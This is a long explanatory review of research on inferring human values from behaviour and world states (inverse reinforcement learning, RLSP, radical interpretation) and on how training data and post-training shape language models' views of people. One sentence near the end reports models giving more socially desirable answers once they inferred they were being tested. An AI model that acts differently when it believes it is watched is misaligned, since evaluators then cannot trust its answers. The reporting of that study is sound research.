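Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of something. For any pair that fits Nora's behaviour, a program can work out her policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so it is close to the minimum. The ordinary reading has to contain the policy and also specify which of her actions are lapses and how serious each one is.

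Suppose the policy takes a million bits to describe, the degenerate pairs add a hundred bits and the ordinary reading adds ten thousand. A standard way of favouring simpler theories halves a theory's starting probability for every extra bit in its description. The ordinary reading then starts with 2^−9,900 times the probability of each degenerate pair. Observing more of Nora's behaviour doesn't change that ratio, because all of these theories predict her behaviour equally well.

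Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Measuring a program's running time doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Some people have suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. That requirement would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could still meet it by using the indifferent planner for some of Nora's situations and the greedy planner for the rest.

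### Limits of the proof

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the ordinary reading of Nora and every other reading takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a short program be enough for a few basic operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of a reward function. This seems fair, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

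They also conjecture, rather than prove, that the ordinary reading is complex, because formally defining a reasonable reading would probably already solve the problem of finding one. Their evidence is that human biases are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the sizes of many such effects. People also disagree about what is rational, and the same person's opinion can change with the order of the questions. An observer who settles on one reading of Nora has therefore made many choices that her behaviour did not determine.

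The argument about reversed signs would still apply if this conjecture were wrong and human nature had a short description that nobody has found yet. If the ordinary reading is simple, its opposite is almost as simple, because adding two minus signs takes very little code. An observer who relies only on simplicity therefore has no good reason to think that Nora wants to lose weight rather than gain it.

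An observer who could look inside a person's head might infer their values more reliably than one who saw only their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, though he has been playing as if he had them. Alice stays in the hand. She may want the money and have calculated the odds from the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to enjoy a big win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. She would then be hoping to lose, so in this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might find that it used only the cards, which would show that she wanted the money. But they would first have to know which part of her brain's activity represented the cards, and that requires interpretation too.

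### How people manage it

An obvious objection is that people work out what others want all the time. Nora's friends can tell that she wants to lose weight, and she agrees with them. They also correctly predict that she will thank them if they stop bringing chocolates to dinner. If wants cannot be inferred from behaviour, it is hard to see how her friends know this.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the result applies to people as well, so people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation alone. Nora's friends might assume, for example, that people generally want to be healthy, that an aim someone states calmly in the morning counts for more than what she does when she is tired, and that people who regret an action probably did not want to do it. Nora makes the same assumptions about herself, which is why she agrees with her friends. Her agreement is good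 evidence that they interpret people the same way, but it is independent evidence that the interpretation is right only if she has some other access to her own wants.

This reply seems logically right to me, but much of the objection still holds, because behaviour is very informative once the assumptions are in place.

That holds mainly for ordinary people in ordinary situations. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, so even the shared assumptions vary between cultures.

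A language model could pick up normative assumptions from its training text, which is full of people explaining what other people want. If thousands of forum posts describe late-night chocolate as a lapse, the model can learn to describe Nora's that way. It would then rely on other people's interpretations as well as on behaviour, and it would inherit their errors. Someone also has to decide to treat these interpretations as evidence of what people want, rather than as more behaviour to predict.

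### Radical interpretation

Philosophers of language have faced a very similar problem. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could come to understand a speaker without knowing anything in advance about his language or beliefs. She can observe which sentences he accepts and when. But whether he accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what he believes, so she can make almost any meaning fit by attributing strange enough beliefs to him. In one of Davidson's examples, a companion admires a passing ketch but calls it a "yawl", a similar kind of boat. He may have misjudged what he saw or may use the word differently.

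Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, which tells interpreters to treat speakers as right, by the interpreters' own standards, as often as is plausible. David Lewis extended charity to wants in a 1974 paper with the same title. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis thought that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and that they should also be roughly those we would have in his place. He later gave an example of what goes wrong without the second requirement. A man who looks after himself may want a long life, but his behaviour might equally fit a desire for a long life unless he was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

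Charity excludes the degenerate readings of Nora for the same reason. Nobody in her place would want nothing, or want exactly whatever she happened to do. Davidson and Lewis also thought that charity is part of what it means to attribute beliefs and desires to someone. If they are right, "Nora wants nothing" misuses "wants" and is not a serious rival to the ordinary reading. That would be a good answer to anyone who concludes from Armstrong and Mindermann's result that there is no fact about what Nora wants. But it would not help a developer avoid normative assumptions, because a system that has only observed behaviour lacks the principle of charity until someone supplies it.

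Charity also makes the interpreter's own outlook the standard, so it works well when the interpreter and the other person are alike but can mislead when they differ. If Nora skipped lunch for religious reasons, an interpreter who could not imagine wanting to do that might conclude that she was dieting.

### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers assume one of the standard models of choice and hope it is close enough to how people actually choose. Skalse and Abate worked out what remains undetermined about people's values under this assumption, and how much an error in the model can distort the values researchers infer.

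Even if the model is exactly right, several reward functions usually fit the same policy, which is called partial identifiability. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change what a person should do. Other differences are harmless only while the person's surroundings stay the same. Suppose Nora always orders the dish of the day, which is fish half the time and curry half the time, and she never gets to choose between them. Her orders reveal only the average value of the two dishes to her. She may love fish and be indifferent to curry, or the reverse. A system can predict her orders in this canteen without knowing which is true, but it would need to know if the canteen started serving only fish.

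Skalse and Abate prove that this holds generally. Under all three standard models, the inferred reward function is safe to use in the environment where the system learned it, but it is not guaranteed to work in a new one. Observing a perfectly rational person in enough different environments would remove this kind of ambiguity, but not the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, which comes from not knowing how rational the person is.

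Errors in the model itself can be worse. IRL systems usually assume a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. If the factor is 0.9, a reward of 9 today exactly cancels a penalty of 10 tomorrow, so a reward function can include both without affecting anyone's choices. If the true factor is 0.95, the penalty counts as 9.5 and the pair is a net loss of 0.5. With a reward of 9,000 and a penalty of 10,000, the loss is 500. These pairs can be any size, so even a tiny error in the discount factor can make the inferred reward function badly wrong. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the assumed effects of actions.

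Much behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically rather than by a constant factor, so the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose Nora values chocolate at 5 and the benefit of going without it, which arrives a day later, at 8, and that she divides each value by one plus the delay in days. At night, the chocolate is worth 5 and the benefit 4, so she eats it. A day earlier, the chocolate was worth 2.5 and the benefit about 2.7, so she planned not to eat it. A system that assumes she discounts by a constant factor close to 1 would see her eat the chocolate and wrongly conclude that she values it more than the benefit.

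Skalse and Abate conclude that researchers should be cautious about using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to learn what people want. Their results are about what can be guaranteed, and do not rule out a system that does well most of the time. They cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that wrong models of how people choose can cause large errors, but the errors shrink as the models improve. A developer could also program the system to treat enormous rewards and penalties that cancel out as unlikely, but that would be another normative assumption.

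What someone does also depends on how she thinks the world works, which makes her values harder to infer from her behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this problem in AI agents. It assumes that the agent makes the best choice given its beliefs, that it knows the effects of its decisions in a familiar setting, and that the observer can see what it is trying to maximise. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Given the AI's past behaviour, the advantage it expects from the second treatment could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose. The paper also shows that in other cases the observer can at least rule out some decisions.

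### Values that people never show

Even a perfect reading of someone's behaviour would leave out most of what she cares about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he does not want a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. He uses the term "value generalization problem" for the task of predicting such values from the limited sample that people reveal. Statistics can help with some of it, as when Spotify predicts that a listener will like a band she has never heard. They are less useful for wants that depend on personal circumstances, and there is no data on events that have never happened.

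De Font-Reaulx proposes to infer a person's values from their other values. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health. In this account, the value of an outcome o is V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), where r(o) is its value for its own sake and Impact(o, x) is the difference it makes to x, another thing the person cares about. This impact is the expected value of how x turns out if o happens, minus the expected value if it does not.

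His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so the impact is 6. If the injection itself is worth −1, being vaccinated is worth 5 to her overall. A simple IRL system given data on her vaccination might record that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. Without her reason, it would have no basis for inferring that she would also like to avoid flu in other ways.

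This is a convincing account of how people predict each other's reactions to things that have never happened. It solves a different problem from the one Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because it starts from values the system already has right and assumes that people connect means to ends sensibly. If those starting values are wrong, the errors will spread to everything the system infers from them. Inferring values from behaviour is also risky, since Miriam may have had the vaccine only because her employer required it.

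De Font-Reaulx leaves open what to do about wants based on false beliefs. If someone smokes only because he thinks it harmless, a system must go by either what he wants now or what he would want if he knew the facts. The formula can be used to calculate both, but not to choose which to act on.

### Two tests

Nobody can look up a real person's true reward function, so it is hard to check how well these inferences work. Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, avoided this problem by simulating people. They had a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters in a grid world where they met guards, merchants and prisoners. They assigned each character one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine "belief systems", moral outlooks from Dungeons & Dragons such as "lawful good" and "chaotic evil". They then trained other programs to identify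 a character's motivation and belief system from its behaviour. The final dataset had 10,338 episodes.

The programs identified the motivation 98 to 100% of the time. The best of them identified the belief system 34.0% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Success varied by belief system, from 59.4% for chaotic evil to 23.2% for lawful neutral. Starace and Soule say belief systems were harder to identify than motivations because several belief systems can fit the same act. A character who keeps picking up treasure is probably after wealth, but one who helps a stranger may be acting from duty, from compassion or because the rules require it. When the researchers increased the share of the grid devoted to encounters that tested the characters' values from 30% to 81%, one type of program improved only from 19.2% to 23.0%.

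These results fit the theory, but they don't measure how much human behaviour reveals about values. The programs learned from examples labelled with the right answers, which nobody has for real people, so the test was too easy in that respect. It may also have been too hard, because the characters did not always act their parts. In one episode, a warden offered a chaotic evil character power over helpless prisoners, and the character reported him to the authorities. The scoring system still rated this as highly consistent with the role. Starace and Soule think Llama's safety training may cause such behaviour. If characters with different outlooks behave alike because the model plays them badly, a low score is only weak evidence that real outlooks cannot be inferred.

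The near-perfect score for motivations also depended on which language model played the characters. When three other models played them, the same programs identified motivations only 59 to 64% of the time and belief systems 11 to 22% of the time. The programs had learned how one model acts out a wish for wealth or safety, and much of what they learned did not apply to the others.

The second test used real people. For *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 190 White and 110 Latino adults in the United States to play a version of the video game Overcooked. Players had 60 seconds to make and deliver as many onion soups as they could. In a neighbouring kitchen, another player had to walk much further for onions and kept asking for help. Participants did not know that this player was a bot. They could leave onions for it on a bridge between the kitchens, but that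 took time from their own cooking. In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14.

Oliveira and colleagues then used IRL to infer a reward function for each group. If an onion in one's own pot counts as 1, the inferred reward for an onion in the other player's hands was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. AI agents with these reward functions kept the same order in six new kitchen layouts. In a different task, where the agents could donate money to a poorer agent, the agent trained on Latino players donated more often.

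The step from onions to money is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers themselves decided that an onion in the other player's hands corresponded to money in the other agent's account, and copied the numbers across. They never gave the human players the donation task, so the experiment shows that the agents carried a difference between the groups into a new setting, but not that people would have done the same. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local tradition of gift-giving.

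It is also unclear how well the inferred numbers reflect stable cultural values. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and the researchers note that gender may also have influenced how people played. The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in the first round. Players whom the bot helped in the second round shared about twice as much in the third as in the first, so a minute of help raised sharing by a larger proportion than the difference between the groups. Individuals also varied widely within each group. The gap of 0.10 onions between the groups was less than half the standard deviation in either, so a group's reward function is a poor guide to any one member.

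Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, suggests in the University of Washington's account that the method would scale with more, and more varied, data from each culture. More varied data would help to show whether the groups differ outside this game, but it would not by itself show why people shared. Some players may have cared about the other cook, while others may have felt watched, expected a favour in return, or not minded losing points, since their pay did not depend on the score. The researchers measured only what players did and never asked them what they thought of the other player.

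## Inferring values from the traces people leave

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) argued that the way people have arranged their surroundings is evidence of what they want, and introduced a method for inferring their preferences from it. For example, a household robot that starts up for the first time while nobody is home can't watch anyone act, but it can see that shoes are in pairs by the door and notebooks are together on one shelf.

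Inferring values from traces has a practical aim, because people who give a robot a task usually forget to mention most of what it should leave alone. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) uses the example of cleaning a room. Someone has to decide where notebooks go, whether the clothes on the floor need washing, and whether a business card with gum on it is rubbish or a keepsake. A shelf full of notebooks shows where notebooks go, but the room may hold no clue about what to do with the card.

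### Simulating the past

The method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which ordinarily starts from a series of a person's actions. RLSP instead uses a single snapshot of the world after the person, whom Shah and colleagues call Alice, has finished acting.

1. Suppose a reward function. The programmer lists features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases, and the reward function gives each one a number of points, positive or negative.

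2. Simulate the pasts that could have led to the snapshot. The program assumes that Alice usually takes the better action by her own reward function, and works out how likely she was to take each route through the room.

3. Weight each past by its probability, given the snapshot and the supposed reward function. If the vase in the snapshot is whole, any past in which Alice broke it gets a weight of zero.

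4. Adjust the reward function. For each past, the program calculates which change in the points would have made Alice's actions more likely. It averages these changes, using the weights from step 3, moves the points a little in that direction, and returns to step 2.

Repeating the steps leads towards the reward function that makes the snapshot most likely. The likelihood is a sum over possible pasts:

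p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋ₙ) × Π [π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)]

Here θ is the list of points, s₀ is the snapshot, and s₋ₙ is the state of the room n steps earlier, when Alice began. At each step t, sₜ is the state of the room and aₜ is what Alice does. The term p(s₋ₙ) is the probability that the room started out that way, π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) is the probability that someone with the reward function θ would take that action in that state, and P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the action would produce the next state. Π multiplies the last two terms together over all the steps, and multiplying the result by p(s₋ₙ) gives the probability of one complete past. Σ adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in s₀.

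### The vase

In the main example, Alice tells the robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. She has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone who doesn't care about the vase takes the short route past it on 60% of crossings and breaks it on half of those. The vase then survives 70% of single crossings, and the probability that it survives ten is 0.7^10, or about 0.03. If Alice avoids the vase, the probability is about 1. An intact vase is therefore about 35 times as likely if she cares, and a robot that started with even odds should now be about 97% sure that she does.

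If the vase stands in a corner where nobody walks, it will survive whether or not Alice cares about it. The likelihood of finding it intact is 1 in both cases, so finding it intact doesn't change the odds that she cares about it, however long she has lived there.

The calculation also depends on the number of crossings, which the snapshot doesn't show. If Alice moved in yesterday and has crossed the room only twice, an indifferent person would have left the vase whole 49% of the time, and the robot should be only about 67% sure. RLSP likewise has to be given a length for the past. Shah and colleagues found that when they set it too short, the method's estimate of what Alice wanted remained uncertain. When they set it too long, RLSP still tended to identify things the robot should avoid, but it did worse at finding tasks the robot should do. For example, if Alice is assumed to have had 100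 steps, picking only two apples implies that she didn't want apples very much.

Even with the right number of crossings, inferring Alice's values requires a normative assumption to rule out the possibility that she hates the vase but always fails to break it.

### Five tests

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five small grid worlds. The robot acted on a combination of the reward function it had inferred and the incomplete one specified in its instructions. They compared RLSP with two simpler ways to prevent damage. One penalises any change in the listed features. The other, relative reachability, penalises actions that make other states of the world harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing.

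| Test | What the instructions left out | RLSP | Penalty on change | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with a vase | Avoid the vase | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Avoid the moving train and the vase | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Apples | Pick apples (there were no instructions) | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Batteries, harder version | Keep the train running | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
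| Distant vase | Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |

In the toy train test, the robot penalized for change immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place. RLSP gave no points for the train's position because it did not help explain the snapshot. In the apple test, the basket was empty when Alice began and held two apples in the snapshot. RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in the basket, so the robot picked more.

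In the battery test, the train was running and one of the two batteries was gone. The RLSP robot put the last battery in the train, as Alice wanted, while both rival methods treated using it as damage. But RLSP also wrongly inferred that Alice disliked having batteries around, because that preference and a wish for a running train would have left almost the same snapshot. The mistake did no harm in this test, but a robot with the same reward function might throw away batteries in another environment.

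In the distant vase test, RLSP was given Alice's starting position. No sensible route from there to her goal went near the vase, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked straight through it. Shah and colleagues then repeated the test without giving RLSP her starting position. Its inference now included pasts in which she had set off from the purple door, from which the shortest route would have broken the vase, and the robot avoided it. Alice had not started there, so the robot got the right answer only because it was missing a true fact about her. A robot in a real home would rarely know where a person had started either, but this is a weak reason to trust its conclusion.

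### What the robot has to be told

Shah and colleagues describe two of their assumptions as unrealistic. RLSP requires that the dynamics of its world, meaning what each action does, are known and that a programmer lists the features by hand.

RLSP depends heavily on both assumptions. An intact vase is evidence of care only because vases break easily, and a robot that thought the vase was unbreakable would learn nothing from finding it intact. The list of features marks broken vases as something that might matter before RLSP simulates any possible past. A real room has countless other features, such as the exact angle of every chair, and most of them don't reflect what anyone wants.

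RLSP also assumes that if people like the way something is, their actions made it so. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is there in spite of what they do, so RLSP would not infer that they want it. The opposite mistake is also possible: a traffic jam results from the actions of thousands of drivers, and a method that treats it as the work of one sensible person would conclude that she likes traffic jams. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling several people with different goals, which might help, but the model would then have to determine who did what.

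RLSP is also biased towards leaving things alone. It assumes that Alice's choices led to the present state, so it will probably give that state a very high score, and a robot that has the option of doing nothing may take it. This is a sensible default for vases, but it would be a poor one for a nurse whose rota has been bad for years because she has no power to change it.

### Later work

RLSP has to consider every possible state of its world, which is feasible in a small grid but not in a home. A room with 50 objects that could each be in ten places has 10^50 arrangements. Lindner and Shah present a successor, Deep RLSP, which replaces the hand-coded features with learned ones and uses learned models to work backwards from the snapshot. These models estimate what the person just did and what the world was like before that, so the program can sample plausible pasts instead of considering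 every possible one.

The researchers tested Deep RLSP on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Given one state from a robot performing a skill as well as possible, Deep RLSP could learn to reproduce the skill. This was progress towards removing the assumptions of known dynamics and hand-coded features. But the state came from an ideal performer with a single goal, and a moving body's pose probably reveals more about what it is doing than a room reveals about its owner.

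*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed another way to read a snapshot. It treats the state of the world as a choice people made, usually without thinking of it as one, from all the states they could have brought about. If a carpet beside a paved path is spotless, people must have avoided walking on it, so the robot should too. The paper's formula averages the reward over all the pasts that lead to a state, counting each equally, and gives the state a higher probability the higher its average is compared with those of other states. RLSP instead adds up the probabilities of the pasts.

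This version makes it easier to combine a snapshot with other evidence, such as a spoken instruction or a push that corrects the robot's arm. In an example with a rug, Jeon and colleagues found that the snapshot narrowed down the possible reward functions as much as an instruction or a correction did. They warn that the robot has to guess what the alternatives were. A robot can infer little about a tenant from neatly paired shoes if her landlord paired them before she moved in.

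These results are now mainly of historical interest. The program's public code was last changed in May 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms' listing, *deep-rlsp*, although researchers often leave code alone once they have published the paper. A current AI model that accepts images could recognise a vase, and its training text would already have included the fact that people dislike breaking them. It would not need to simulate Alice's past, but it would be relying on a different kind of evidence, what other people had written about vases, which may be wrong about hers.

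### How much a better reasoner could infer

A much more intelligent system might extract far more from the same room. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the best-known argument for this. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140, and stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The flickering stops after about six weeks, and another message arrives ten years later. People gradually work out that the messages are frames of a film from a universe with different physics. They learn its laws and eventually outwit the slow-thinking aliens who sent the film. The humans represent an AI, and the aliens represent its makers.

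Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein fell far short of fully using his observations. He claimed that a superintelligence that updated its beliefs perfectly would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps not the leading one, by the time it had seen three webcam frames of a falling apple.

He accepted that inference from data has limits. One bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, so picking out one of about a million equally likely hypotheses takes at least 20 bits on average. A repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version. A bit reveals nothing about a quantity if the two are completely uncorrelated across all the worlds the reasoner considers possible.

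The pseudonymous blogger titotal disputed the apple example in 2023. Two apples in a webcam video fall side by side without moving towards each other, which looks like evidence that masses don't attract. To explain this with Newton's theory, the reasoner has to imagine an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Three frames would also fit endless other laws, and titotal simulated an apple and some grass without Newton's or Einstein's gravity.

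Some readers replied that Yudkowsky had claimed only that relativity would be among the hypotheses, and that its equations are short enough for a reasoner fluent in the mathematics to think of early. That is a fair defence of what he wrote, but a reasoner with many possible hypotheses does not yet know which is true. Others noted that the reasoner would also have to guess that there is a camera, a planet and an apple tree, which is harder than guessing the laws.

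The claim has had little experimental support. A 2009 discussion, *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, considered a program that had found physical laws in data. The program's designers had told it to look for quantities that stay constant, which is a large hint. A commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky called the program "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agreed that it did not support his claim.

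Even if Yudkowsky is right about physics, his argument may not extend to what people value. Physical laws may have a very short description, so a few observations could reveal a lot about them, but Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that a reasonable account of a person's wants and biases is long. In Yudkowsky's story, people start to work out the aliens' psychology only after aliens have appeared in the film and tried to teach them a word, and they learn more by talking to them. A reader who commented on the essay made a similar point, arguing that a video of a falling rock would reveal nothing about human psychology, however cleverly a machine studied it, because it seems equally likely to have come from humans or from any number of alien species. Another reader replied that the video might reveal a little, since physics may limit what kinds of mind can exist, but agreed that a machine would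 need more direct data, such as answers to questions, to learn much.

### Computing power and information

A system can fail to infer what Alice wants because it lacks computing power or information, and a faster computer helps only with the first problem. If Alice has five possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences. A system that cannot handle them all may miss a conclusion that the snapshot supports. RLSP's step-by-step calculation and Deep RLSP's backward models both address this difficulty.

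The problem with the vase in the corner is a lack of information, so no amount of computing would change the odds. Yudkowsky's condition about uncorrelated bits generalizes this point.

It is not always obvious whether a system has missed the evidence or the evidence does not exist. RLSP considers only whether Alice would have walked into the vase, but a better reasoner might notice that there is no dust on it, or that she kept it when she moved house. Ten independent clues like these, each 1.2 times as likely if she cares about the vase, would together raise even odds to about 6 to 1. A more capable system could therefore learn quite a lot from a vase even when RLSP learns nothing from it. But some differences in what people value leave no trace. Alice may keep the vase because she loves it or because her mother visits on Sundays. If she would treat it identically either way, only asking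 her could show whether she would mind losing it after her mother's death.

A system can also learn to interpret a scene by interacting with the people in it. Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, trained AI agents to collect apples near a simulated human, who became angry and took apples back if an agent had collected too many. An agent could scare the human away with an electric fence, but using it carried a penalty, so agents benefited from anticipating the anger. Wichers then trained a program to tell from an agent's internal activity whether the human was content, using only 50 labelled examples. It scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program trained on the picture of the scene scored 0.80, and one that used agents unaffected by the human's anger scored 0.79.

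The agents worked from the same pictures, so their internal activity could not contain more information about a particular scene than the picture did. Many encounters had given them a sense of which details mattered. Wichers expects that agents trained without humans, even simulated ones, would not learn human preferences this way. But the simulated human followed one simple rule about apples, and real people are much harder to learn about.

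## How training data shapes a model's picture of people

Wichers's agents learned about a simulated human by interacting with it. A language model that has only been pre-trained has learned about people from text alone, and much of human life is missing from that text. A nurse's opinion of night shifts can influence the model only if she writes it down, somebody keeps the text and puts it online, and a developer includes it in the training data. Post-training can then strengthen or weaken that influence. Some people and opinions are much more likely than others to influence the model.

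### Who writes

Suppose 10% of nurses want to abolish night shifts, and they post online five times as often as other nurses. In a group of 100 nurses, those 10 write 50 posts for every 90 the others write, or about 36% of the total. A model that counts posts would estimate that more than a third of nurses want to abolish night shifts.

The posts alone don't contain enough information to correct this. The same 36% would appear if 36% of nurses held the view and everyone posted equally often, or if 74% held it and posted a fifth as often as the rest. Someone who knew the posting rates could divide each group's posts by its rate and recover the true 10%, but a forum doesn't show how many nurses read it without posting.

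Many people write nothing online. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) note in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that training data is unlikely to represent cultures that rely on speech more than writing, or the 37% of the world's population that, by the figure they cite, has never used the internet.

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari and colleagues reported that GPT's answers most resembled those of people in rich Western societies. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), Liu, Kaneko and Chu tested newer models, including GPT-5, on 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about politics, religion and ethics since 1981. The models stated what percentage of people would choose each answer, and the researchers compared these figures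 with the survey results in 66 countries. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.89 for Chile, but only 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar.

The researchers averaged all the countries' answers as a baseline for these scores. That average was closer to most individual countries' answers than DeepSeek-R1's answers were, even though the model's scores look high.

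The amount of text in a language explains only part of the pattern. DeepSeek-R1 comes from a Chinese developer and handles Chinese well, but its answers were not especially close to those of people in China. They were surprisingly close to those of people in Mongolia and Slovakia, perhaps because opinion in these countries is near the global average.

Some of the gap also comes from how researchers ask the questions. GPT-5's score for China rose from 0.83 to 0.86 when researchers asked in Chinese, and to 0.90 when they asked in English but told it to answer as someone from China. The model had evidently learned more about Chinese opinion than its default answers showed.

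### What people find worth writing

People rarely write down what they take for granted. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans seldom mention their own race because they see it as the norm, so when a text calls someone White, the writer may well belong to another group. Text that mentions people with impaired vision may also come from outside the group, but in this case because others often write about them.

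People also rarely say who they are in what they write. A blind woman may post about immigration without mentioning that she is blind, so a model cannot connect her opinion with blindness, though it can easily connect the word "blind" with what sighted people write about blindness. If a user asks the model to speak as a blind person, it may produce an outsider's idea of one, which Wang and colleagues call misportrayal.

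In 2023, researchers tested whether four models, of which GPT-4 was the most capable, portray a group more as its members do or as outsiders imagine it. They recruited 3,200 people covering 16 American identities. Some answered as themselves and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers compared each model's answers with both sets using six measures of similarity, which gave 24 comparisons per identity. On what it is like to belong to the group, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. One model, giving a visually impaired person's views on immigration, apologised that it "may not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border", although few sighted Americans form their views on immigration by looking at the border.

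The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, where identity made little difference to the answers. It was also often weaker when the researchers used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man". This supports their explanation, because names often appear beside text that people wrote themselves. The training data does contain insiders' own accounts, but a group label is a poor way to elicit them.

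People also write things they would not say in conversation, which can make the written record more revealing. A nurse who would never tell a colleague or a pollster about a dangerous mistake may describe it in a diary or on an anonymous forum. Novels describe relief at a parent's death, or envy, in more detail than most people would offer a stranger. A reader of such texts may know things about nurses that a longtime colleague does not.

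This is a strong reason not to treat the record as merely a poor substitute for contact. But the nurses who confess online are not a random sample, and novelists choose what makes a good story. Diaries, fiction and forums therefore show that some people have a feeling, and what it is like, much better than they show how many people have it. A model's answers may also be less frank than the text it was trained on. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Salecha and colleagues in which models gave more socially desirable answers to personality questionnaires once they could infer that someone was testing them.

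### What gets kept and selected

Books and news articles are edited to remove mistakes and bad arguments, and developers like to train on such text because it improves a model's writing. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* that training on edited text may also give models a mistaken impression of how people behave. For example, a published article about changing jobs sets out the writer's reasons in order and leaves out the weeks spent avoiding the decision. The explanation is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. A test would require training otherwise identical models on edited and unedited text.

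Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared models with three successive waves of the World Values Survey and found that the models matched the most recent wave best, even though their training data includes many old books. A model is more likely to be out of date because its data ends too early, as in the example of nurses' falling ratings, than because the data includes old books.

Developers seldom publish what they leave out of their training data, so there is little direct evidence about it. Comparing a finished model's picture of people with survey results can show that the picture is skewed, but not whether the cause was the writers, the editors or the developer's selection.

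### What post-training rewards

The effects of post-training are easier to isolate, because researchers can compare a model before and after it. One reason to expect less variety afterwards is that a model gets the most approval by always giving the most popular answer. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. A model that gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time will match a randomly chosen rater's preference 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), while a model that always gives A will match it 70% of the time. Training purely for approval would therefore eliminate B. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which preserves some of the variety.

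The raters' opinions can also shape a model's. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues found in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) that OpenAI's instruction-tuned models agreed more with the demographic groups the company's raters came from. The same review reports that several studies have found that models lean left, but that a 2024 study found too little evidence that they hold a consistent political outlook across policy areas.

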